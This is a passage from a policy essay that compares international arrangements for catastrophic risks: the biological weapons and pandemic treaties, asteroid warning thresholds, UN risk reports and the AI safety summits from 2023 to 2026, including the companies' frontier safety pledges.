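The convention also has far fewer resources than the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Its annual budget is just over 2.1 million dollars, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide with figures from September 2024. A conference in 2022 decided to enlarge the convention's support unit from three people to four. The chemical weapons treaty has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

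| Body or treaty | Yearly budget | Staff | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | More than €400 million, over a third of it for verification | About 2,500 | Yes |
| OPCW | €83 million | About 500 | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About $2.1 million | 4 | No |

A state that belongs to a treaty can still free-ride on the other members, and a larger budget does not protect an organisation from this. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The OPCW warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

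Biological material is harder to inspect than nuclear material for technical reasons too. A few cells can grow into a large stock within days, so an inspector learns little by measuring how much is stored. Equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and companies worry that inspections will expose trade secrets. Negotiators nevertheless spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a protocol for declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, and the talks collapsed because they required consensus.

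Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments, assistance to countries under attack and the convention's institutions. It too decides by consensus. In December 2025 it failed to finish its report, having agreed on about half of the draft, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recounts. The convention's annual meeting began three days later. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the meeting, planned for three days, closed on the first. Russian objections to how observers take part have limited the annual meetings to formalities since 2022.

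CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by August 2026 delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. The figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because agreement on any paragraph lapses if they reject the whole text. On the first day of the ninth session, several governments refused to confirm wording their own diplomats had accepted in private.

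Some old disputes remain. Countries that import biological equipment want a way to challenge exporters who refuse to sell it, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might end up in a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also calls these transfers deeply contested. Delegates disagree about whether new bodies should work by consensus and whether any verification measures could be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the wording on binding measures and opposed letting donors such as the European Union, which is not a member, pay into a proposed assistance fund.

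The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. If states agree, they would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another to organise assistance. The draft proposes a further working group on verification, so inspections would be left for later talks even if states accepted all of it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that failure could make the whole process implode.

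Biological weapons have not become widespread in the half-century since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, contrary to many predictions. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the convention played a major part in this. A shared norm can restrain governments that have little use for such weapons, but it offers less protection against a single government or group that wants them, and that case matters most for a pathogen that could spread worldwide.

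### Pandemics: an agreement waiting for its annex

States have long had binding rules on the spread of disease. The current International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. Covid-19 showed that the rules did little to make countries prepare or to get vaccines shared.

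On 20 May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the world's first. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. The United States, which has the largest pharmaceutical industry of any country, is outside the agreement. It left the negotiations in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the WHO that took effect a year later.

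Countries that join the agreement will have to plan how to prevent and monitor outbreaks, strengthen their health systems, and support research and the production of medicines in more parts of the world. Much of the agreement leaves the details to national law and available resources. It also states that the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, impose vaccination or change a country's laws.

The most contested part is a system for sharing pathogens and the products companies develop from them. Laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices.

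In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Bostrom did not discuss this form of the holdout problem, in which a poor country withholds cooperation over a reasonable complaint about fairness. The case supports Kaul's view that an unfair scheme will also supply less of the public good. In 2011 the WHO's members settled the matter for influenza by setting up a separate exchange of samples for vaccines and other benefits.

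For other pathogens, negotiators put the details into an annex and missed their original deadline of May 2026. The WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), sent jointly from Geneva and Brasília that June, urged leaders to complete the work. According to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), negotiators had still not agreed in the autumn on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, what countries must do after detecting one, which laboratories and databases would take part, or who would sit on the advisory group. In November, the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou was appointed to lead the negotiations, as Cullinan reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The negotiators now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member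 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Eighteen months after its adoption, it binds no country, and the older health regulations remain in force.

### Asteroids and the case of 2024 YR4

Asteroid defence relies on voluntary cooperation. On 15 February 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. A UN committee on outer space was meeting in Vienna at the time and already had proposals for handling such threats. The General Assembly welcomed the committee's recommendations that December, and two groups began work in 2014.

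The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and institutes that find asteroids and calculate their paths. NASA coordinates it. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies to consider how a mission might deflect a threatening object. The European Space Agency has chaired it from the start. Membership of either group creates no legal duty, and neither can order a launch. They have agreed on thresholds for action:

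| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues a warning | Above 1% | Above about 10 metres | Any |
| Countries should prepare on the ground | Above 10% | Above about 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| The advisory group starts planning a mission | Above 1% | Above about 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The network applied these rules to an asteroid named 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and early estimates put it at 40 to 90 metres across. By late January 2025, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 was above 1 per cent. On 29 January, the network sent a warning to the mission-planning group and, through the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, to the governments of UN member states.

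The space agencies discussed the asteroid in Vienna in early February and decided it was too soon to recommend a mission. They could not postpone the question for long because the asteroid was moving away. It would become too faint for most telescopes in the spring and stay out of view until 2028, only four years before the possible impact.

NASA's estimate changed quickly as observations came in:

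| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 29 January | Just over 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The peak of 3.1 per cent was the highest astronomers had recorded for an asteroid of this size or larger. It is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 times as wide as the Earth, with every point equally likely. If the Earth lies on that line, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. New observations may shorten the line to 33 Earth widths, and if the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

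The asteroid could have devastated a city but was far too small to threaten humanity. The object that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across. Astronomers have already found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The case gave the network a useful rehearsal for a regional disaster. It is much weaker evidence of whether governments would agree on a deflection mission, because the danger disappeared before anyone had to pay for one or decide whose territory to put at risk. Deflecting an asteroid gradually moves its predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface, so an attempt that falls short could shift the danger from one country to another.

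Voluntary cooperation suits asteroid defense because one rich country can provide most of the protection. NASA funds most of the surveys, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, cutting about half an hour from the asteroid's orbit around a larger one. Other countries contribute telescopes and missions, but a country that contributes nothing does not make an impact more likely.

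### What these arrangements cover

The binding treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on ozone all took effect between 1970 and 1997. They were in place before Bostrom's 2002 paper and decades before governments held their first summit on AI safety in 2023. Set against the five questions from the previous section, they have little in common:

| Hazard | Coverage | Important states outside | Binding duties and checks | Who pays | Response to holdouts |
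|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Listed chemicals; members can add more | None | Limits on production and use; national data and air measurements | Mostly rich countries, through a fund | Trade limits and financial help |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Civilian material in most states | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Ban on acquiring weapons; inspections | All IAEA members, by a scale | Pressure and sanctions, with mixed results |
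| Biological weapons | Any pathogen or toxin intended as a weapon | Israel | Total ban; no inspections | Members, by a scale | Diplomatic persuasion |
| Pandemics | Outbreaks that could spread internationally | The United States, for the new agreement | Reporting duties now; the new agreement is not in force | National budgets and donors | None settled |
| Asteroids | Objects above about 10 metres | None whose absence creates the danger | No binding duties; observatories check each other's results | Mainly the United States | Not needed for detection |

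None of these institutions is responsible for existential risk as such. The IAEA looks for diverted nuclear material, even in amounts that would make only a few bombs, but has no authority over the arsenals that could destroy a civilisation. The asteroid network's rules apply to objects from 10 metres wide and give it no additional powers for one 10 kilometres wide. Several proposals for governing AI take the IAEA as a model, but it too was built around one technology.

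Existing treaties and networks may not cover a danger that fits none of their categories. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, organisms that researchers might one day build from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread through people, animals and plants. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a state to build them as a weapon, but it does not stop a civilian laboratory from creating them out of curiosity, and the health regulations require a report only once something may have gone wrong. No international body had the task of looking for such a risk, so the scientists had to raise the alarm themselves and call for the research to stop.

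## United Nations work on global risk in general

The United Nations is the most likely home for a body that would watch for dangers no existing treaty covers, such as mirror bacteria, because it has 193 member states and its work is not confined to one hazard. Until recently, its documents seldom discussed human extinction except in connection with nuclear weapons. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), Boyd and Wilson searched the UN Digital Library, which holds resolutions, reports and meeting records, for mentions of existential risks. Of the 97 they found, 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war. The documents hardly ever treated existential risks as a category.

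A count like this measures what diplomats and officials talk about, not how well they protect people. Documents on the asteroid network or the health regulations may address a serious hazard without referring to extinction. Nuclear war, by contrast, dominated the count, but UN inspectors have no authority over the largest arsenals. Boyd and Wilson concluded that member states should press for UN action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, similar to existing efforts on nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

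*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey of international rules by Rhodes and Kemp, supports the same conclusion. They found clusters of regulation for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics, though the effectiveness of much of it was doubtful. They found mostly gaps for catastrophic uses of AI, supervolcanoes and unknown risks. They also counted asteroid impacts as a gap, whereas Boyd and Wilson saw them as an area whose governance others could copy. Both views are defensible, because the asteroid network gives warnings but no treaty obliges anyone to act on them.

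### A regular risk report and an Emergency Platform

In September 2020, the UN's members marked its seventy-fifth anniversary by asking Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on their common problems. He responded with *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a 60-page report on topics ranging from vaccines to outer space. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had written a book on existential risk, contributed as an outside expert. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Ord urged international institutions to start dealing with risks more severe than Covid-19, including existential ones.

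In a short passage on major risks, Guterres wrote that the nuclear age had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction, and that new technology, climate change and diseases passed on by animals had since become other possible causes of catastrophe. His economic reasoning resembled Bostrom's. He argued that when states fail to provide global public goods, the result is global public "bads" in the form of serious risks.

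Guterres proposed that the UN give its members a report on global risks every five years, drawing on experts inside and outside the organisation. He also proposed that it prepare an Emergency Platform to quickly bring together governments, UN agencies, international banks, companies and scientists. Any large enough crisis would trigger the platform automatically, whatever its cause. Guterres wanted preparations to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", since the next one might be a pandemic, a war, a cyberattack, a nuclear event or a scientific development gone wrong. No other UN proposal has come as close to Bostrom's idea of treating dangers as one category, including those nobody has foreseen.

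In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres also suggested giving the UN's Trusteeship Council new work on behalf of future generations. The Council has had nothing to supervise since the last trust territory, Palau, became independent in 1994. *Global Public Goods* had made a similar proposal in 1999, for a Global Trusteeship Council. States have not adopted either proposal.

Guterres explained how the platform would work in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). By a complex global shock he meant an event that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's population and has knock-on effects in several sectors. He thought there had been at least two this century, Covid-19 and the surge in living costs in 2022. In the next one, events would run roughly as follows:

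1. The secretary-general consults the president of the General Assembly, the governments and agencies concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council.
2. He or she considers how severe, widespread and complex the shock is, and whether an existing body could handle it.
3. If the secretary-general convenes the platform, UN agencies lend it staff from a list drawn up in advance.
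4. Governments, companies and other participants promise money, expertise or changes of policy, and accept that they will have to account for what they deliver.
5. The platform closes after a fixed period unless the secretary-general extends it.

Much of this was possible already. In April 2022 Guterres had set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions, and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later. He now wanted standing authority from the Assembly so that he would not have to improvise each time. He also wanted the participating agencies, including international financial institutions, to report to him on their part in the response, but they would still answer to their own governing bodies. The brief proposed no penalty for a government that ignored the platform or broke a promise to it.

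By 2023 Guterres had also changed what he meant by "automatic". In 2021 the crisis itself was supposed to trigger the platform, but now the secretary-general would decide. He had also narrowed the range of crises. The seven kinds of shock he listed in the text of the brief don't include artificial intelligence, war or nuclear events, although he had named the last two in 2021. His final item, unforeseen events, could include almost anything.

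The platform has a deeper limitation as protection against existential risk, because it would begin work only after a shock. That suits the disasters Bostrom called endurable. It could also help with a catastrophe that unfolds over months, such as a pandemic, if governments acted on what they heard. But it could not help after a self-replicating machine had consumed the biosphere. The risk report was the more relevant of the two proposals for such dangers, provided it led somebody to act beforehand.

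### What states accepted in the Pact for the Future

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. The Pact is a General Assembly resolution with 56 numbered actions and is not legally binding. Action 54 deals with complex global shocks. Drafts from earlier that year mentioned emergency platforms, but the adopted text does not. In it, member states affirm the secretary-general's role in bringing governments together during a crisis and ask him to consider, within his existing authority and in consultation with them, ways to strengthen the UN's response.

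| | *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Policy brief, 2023 | Pact for the Future, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | A crisis of sufficient scale, automatically | A decision by the secretary-general | The secretary-general's existing role |
| New authority | Terms to be worked out with states | Standing authority from the General Assembly | None |
| Form | An Emergency Platform, convened when needed | The same, with protocols written in advance | No platform |
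| Money | To be settled in the terms of reference | Existing resources and borrowed staff at first | No new fund |

Under Action 54, an armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock, though its effects may. This keeps the secretary-general out of matters that belong to the Security Council, but it also means that the only all-hazards procedure UN members have discussed in detail does not clearly apply to the start of a great-power war.

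According to the 2023 brief, governments liked the general idea in early consultations but asked who would belong to the platform, who would pay for it and what would trigger it. They also worried that it would duplicate existing bodies. Guterres promised full respect for states' sovereignty and political independence to reassure them, but this was evidently not enough. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of matters within any country's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The wording of Action 54 suggests that milder versions of the same concern had already prevailed. Because the members wanted to adopt the Pact by consensus, a government with strong objections could negotiate a weaker provision instead of being outvoted. This is also a holdout problem, although here the states were withholding consent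 from a procedure rather than from a ban on a dangerous technology.

### The two Global Risk Reports

The other proposal from 2021 progressed further. The United Nations (2024) surveyed people for its first Global Risk Report between February and May 2024, and published the results in July 2025. Its staff drew over 100 risks from more than 40 existing reports. Researchers at the University of Denver assessed each risk, and UN officials cut the list to 28.

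The survey drew 1,786 responses. The UN discarded 675, most of them because they were too incomplete, and kept 1,111 from 136 countries. Only 83 came from government representatives. Risk experts and academics contributed 436, civil society organisations 387, private companies 106 and UN staff 86. Europe and North America accounted for 46 per cent of the respondents, and all of Asia east of Iran for about 15 per cent.

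Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and on how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Respondents also estimated when each risk would strike. Finally, each person received five of the risks at random and rated how well international institutions could identify them, make them less likely and limit the damage.

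Respondents ranked failure to act on climate change as the most important risk, followed by large-scale pollution, then false or misleading information. Large-scale war was tenth, a new pandemic twelfth, weapons of mass destruction sixteenth, and AI and other frontier technologies seventeenth. The scores were close, with war at 32.6 and AI at 31.0, so a small shift in opinion could move a risk several places. The preparedness scores also rest on fewer responses than the size of the survey suggests. Each person rated preparedness for only five risks, so at most about 200 people, including roughly 15 government representatives, rated any one of the 28.

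For the second edition, the UN collected about 1,300 responses between 19 February and 24 April 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports. They came from 155 countries, and the United Nations published the results on 15 September. War had become the main worry about the near future. Thirty-six per cent of respondents expected the effects of a large-scale war to reach a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) lists the largest changes in how soon respondents expected each risk:

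| Risk | Change in rank for imminence, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large-scale war | Up 16 |
| Global financial crisis | Up 12 |
| Supply chain collapse | Up 12 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | Up 7 |
| Natural resource shortages | Down 8 |
| Biorisks (disease outbreaks of any origin) | Down 8 |
| Large-scale pollution | Down 10 |
| Biodiversity decline | Down 17 |

Respondents rated inaction on climate change the most important of the 28 risks, although they thought war much more important than before. Some coverage confused imminence with importance. A story by the UN's own news service, reprinted by allAfrica as *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), put war at the top of the experts' fears. War was the only risk in the top six on all four measures of importance, imminence, links with other risks and lack of preparation.

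Concern about AI also grew sharply, including concern about the power that new technology concentrates in few hands. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Respondents thought international institutions least ready for technological dangers, as they largely had in 2024:

| Risk | Rank for preparedness, 2024 | Rank for preparedness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-driven concentration of power | 23rd of 28 | 22nd of 28 |
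| AI and frontier technologies | 21st | 24th |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 27th | 26th |
| Geoengineering disasters | 22nd | 27th |

Pandemics and other biological dangers, by contrast, fell more in perceived importance than any other risk and dropped out of the top ten in every region.

### Why the rankings say little about existential risk

The 36 per cent figure is the share of respondents who expect an outcome, not the probability that it will happen. The survey recorded the opinions of people the UN was able to reach, and some of the change between editions may come from differences in who answered. The UN presents the results as perceptions, which it says are worth measuring because they influence what governments and voters will support.

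That is a fair reason for a survey, but perceptions of risk change with the news. The danger of a pandemic did not fall enough between 2024 and 2026 to explain the drop in concern, and the Pandemic Agreement is still not in force. The UN News story reports the authors' warning that risks slipping down the list may have become less visible rather than less dangerous, and that issues that get less attention often lose funding. A published ranking could add to this effect.

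Perceived readiness can also differ from actual readiness. In 2024, respondents rated international institutions lowest for dealing with events in space, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts. Yet asteroids are among the hazards with the clearest procedures, as the handling of 2024 YR4 showed.

The UN's subject is also much wider than Bostrom's. The first report defined a global risk as something that would have "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet", which includes debt crises, economic stagnation and rising inequality. Bostrom would have called most of these global but endurable. The survey's AI category covers harm from AI in general, with inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples, so the rise in concern about AI does not show how many respondents fear losing control of it.

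The scoring makes this problem worse. Scores between 23 and 37 are consistent with multiplying two ratings out of seven, for a maximum of 49. On such a scale, a respondent who thought human extinction by 2050 almost impossible would give it 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity, for a score of 7. Widespread disinformation, if certain and fairly harmful, might receive 7 and 5, for a score of 35. A war that kills ten million people can also receive the same severity rating, 7, as one that kills everybody. The gap between those outcomes was Bostrom's reason for treating existential risk separately. The method works reasonably well for ranking common problems, but it puts unlikely and irreversible ones at the bottom.

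UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, and the International Science Council commissioned a review of global catastrophic and existential risks with help from specialists at Cambridge. The review followed a 2023 briefing note on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. Such studies fit the subject better than an opinion survey because they can assess how a hazard would kill people and how likely that is, which a survey leaves each respondent to judge.

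### Whether assessment has to come first

A report does not fund protection or require anyone to provide it. Defenders of such reports can argue that states will not share the cost of reducing a risk until they roughly agree on what the risk is. Barrett's result on thresholds partly supports this, since research that narrows the uncertainty about where a catastrophe begins may make a treaty easier to sustain. Climate policy is a partial precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, published its first report in 1990, and states agreed on a framework convention two years later. After three decades of further assessments, states still have not cut emissions enough.

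The UN also lacked the means to assess different hazards together. *In a World of Pandemics and 'Black Sky Hazards'*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that global analyses of what might cause crises have usually been one-off exercises limited to a single sector, and that they are too sensitive to the preferences of certain member states. A repeated survey of 28 risks addresses the one-off, single-sector problem. It does less about the lack of analysis, because adding up opinions does not show where a threshold lies.

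The survey's own results suggest that lack of information is not the main problem. As obstacles to managing risks, the 2024 respondents mentioned weak governance and coordination 1,568 times and lack of political consensus 1,388 times. Inadequate data came fifth, with 823 mentions. Respondents also rated international institutions better at identifying risks (an average of 4.7 out of 7) than at reducing them or limiting the damage (4.1 each). The case for assessment is stronger for AI, where identification scored only 4.2, hardly better than the rest.

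In the first edition, Guterres promised to immediately create a team to deal with risks from false information, to finish standard procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, in line with Action 54, and to publish a second report by December 2026. The second report came out three months early. The first two promises concern how the UN's own staff work, and neither could give the secretary-general new powers over states or require a government to spend money. The UN set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, a month after the first report appeared, but its members had already agreed to create them in a compact attached to the 2024 Pact.

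The warnings did not lead to more funding either. The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 amid a cash shortage caused by unpaid contributions, and 86 per cent of respondents to the second survey called funding for risk reduction inadequate. Guterres wrote in his foreword that people now saw the institutions expected to respond as less able to act than two years before. Fourteen months between publications is too short a time to judge the exercise a failure, since the climate panel needed longer to influence a treaty. But *Our Common Agenda* had proposed linking the report to governance arrangements for each risk and to the action needed, and neither edition has come with such a link. No ranking in the Global Risk Report triggers a response the way the asteroid network's thresholds do. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide whether the rankings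 in a third edition should trigger a response.

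## The AI summits, from Bletchley in 2023 to Bridgetown in 2026

Three months before the UN began its first survey of global risks, governments started a separate series of meetings on AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the agenda widened from safety to investment and access. Two meetings in November 2026 focused on safety again. No state has accepted a binding obligation at any of these meetings.

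### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Sunak wanted to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. All 28 countries at the summit, including the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed to identify the risks that worried them all, study them together, and develop policies that could differ from country to country. The declaration set no limits on any model and had no budget.

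On the second day Sunak convened a smaller group without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and leading developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They informally agreed that governments should take part in testing advanced models. Three of the four developers that had agreed to open their systems before release had not yet done so, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

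Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). It gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety, so the agenda had begun to widen within seven months. In an annex, the leaders also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

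Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they recognised that AI able "to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks. They agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not sign.

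### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more had joined by February 2025, when the British government last updated its list. Each company promised to do roughly the following:

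1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could do so.
5. Publish a safety framework covering these points before the summit in France.

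The fourth promise is the most demanding commitment signed at these summits, since it could require a company to abandon a valuable product. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so one with lax thresholds could keep the promise and still release something dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany them.

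Publication is the easiest commitment to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published their frameworks, several only days before the February deadline. The 12 included most of the leading American developers. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that had not published one.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, then assessed the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They drew up 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent.

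Many of the criteria go beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul, so these scores do not measure broken promises. However, the companies generally failed to specify a capability level at which they would pause development, and that gap bears directly on the pledge. Without a specified level, outsiders cannot tell when a company ought to stop.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitment to transparency, because Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published information on its safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the companies had agreed to be transparent but not on who would judge whether they were.

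The pledge may have mattered most as a model for legislation. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the EU requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. Those duties are enforceable, but each was set by a single jurisdiction and applies to companies that do business there.

### Paris and New Delhi: investment and access

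France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement concentrates on jobs, energy use, AI in the public interest and narrowing digital divides. Its signatories praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but did not agree on any of the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

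About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Britain had hosted the first summit 15 months earlier, so its refusal showed how far the summits had moved from their original purpose.

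Much of the news from the Paris summit was about money. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned private investment in French AI, and the European Commission presented a plan to raise 200 billion euros across the EU. Governments, companies and foundations also started Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects, with an initial 400 million dollars.

India continued in this direction with the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit of the series in a developing country, and tens of thousands of people attended. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the declaration. They called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust", as Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) reports, and supported voluntary projects on skills,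 science, energy efficiency and access to computing. Developers also made new commitments to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, but they did not add to the promises about dangerous models.

The United States signed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said at the same summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. It could sign because the declaration contained no requirements that conflicted with this position.

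### Was the wider agenda a mistake?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to security risks and the speed of AI progress. Before the New Delhi summit, analysts expected few strong pledges because the agenda was so broad and earlier promises had been vague, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. The summits last only two or three days, so time spent on job training leaves less time to settle when a company should stop training a model.

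The narrower agenda had critics too. Shortly before Bletchley, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals also called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, complaining that Sunak had neglected the workers and communities AI already affected. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, argued in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* for doing everything possible to both reduce the risks and bring about good outcomes.

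Access can also contribute to safety. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, as saying that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A country with no such team may be slow to notice an attack that uses AI, and the damage can spread abroad. Models can also be less safe in languages their developers seldom test, so countries that learn to test models may find faults the developers missed.

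There is also a diplomatic argument for a broad agenda, since a country that gets nothing from AI might be as reluctant to accept limits on it as Indonesia was to share its flu samples. In Paris and New Delhi, however, governments discussed access without asking for any safety obligations in return. The wider agenda may have earned goodwill, but it did not produce a bargain like the one that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol.

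### How the declarations describe the danger

None of the summit declarations contains the word "existential". The nearest the signatories came to it was at the first summit, where they warned of catastrophic harm:

| Declaration | Governments that signed | Severe harm | Control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" |
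| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" | AI able "to evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and two regional bodies | No comparable wording | No comparable wording |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | No comparable wording | No comparable wording |
| Paris, November 2026 | 9 at first, 18 two weeks later | "large-scale damages" | "loss of control" |

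"Catastrophic" is a weaker word than "existential". A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month would be catastrophic, but Bostrom would have called it endurable. Loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, is closer to the badly programmed superintelligence he feared. But the term covers everything from a runaway program that engineers shut down after a day to one that nobody can ever stop, and the signatories did not distinguish between these cases.

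The number of signatories rose as the warnings disappeared and was much lower when they returned. This resembles Barrett's finding that large coalitions form when little is at stake, but his model concerns costly contributions, and signing a declaration requires almost none. Bletchley does not fit the pattern either, since the United States and China both accepted its wording. A change of government in Washington probably explains more than the wording does.

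### The International AI Safety Report

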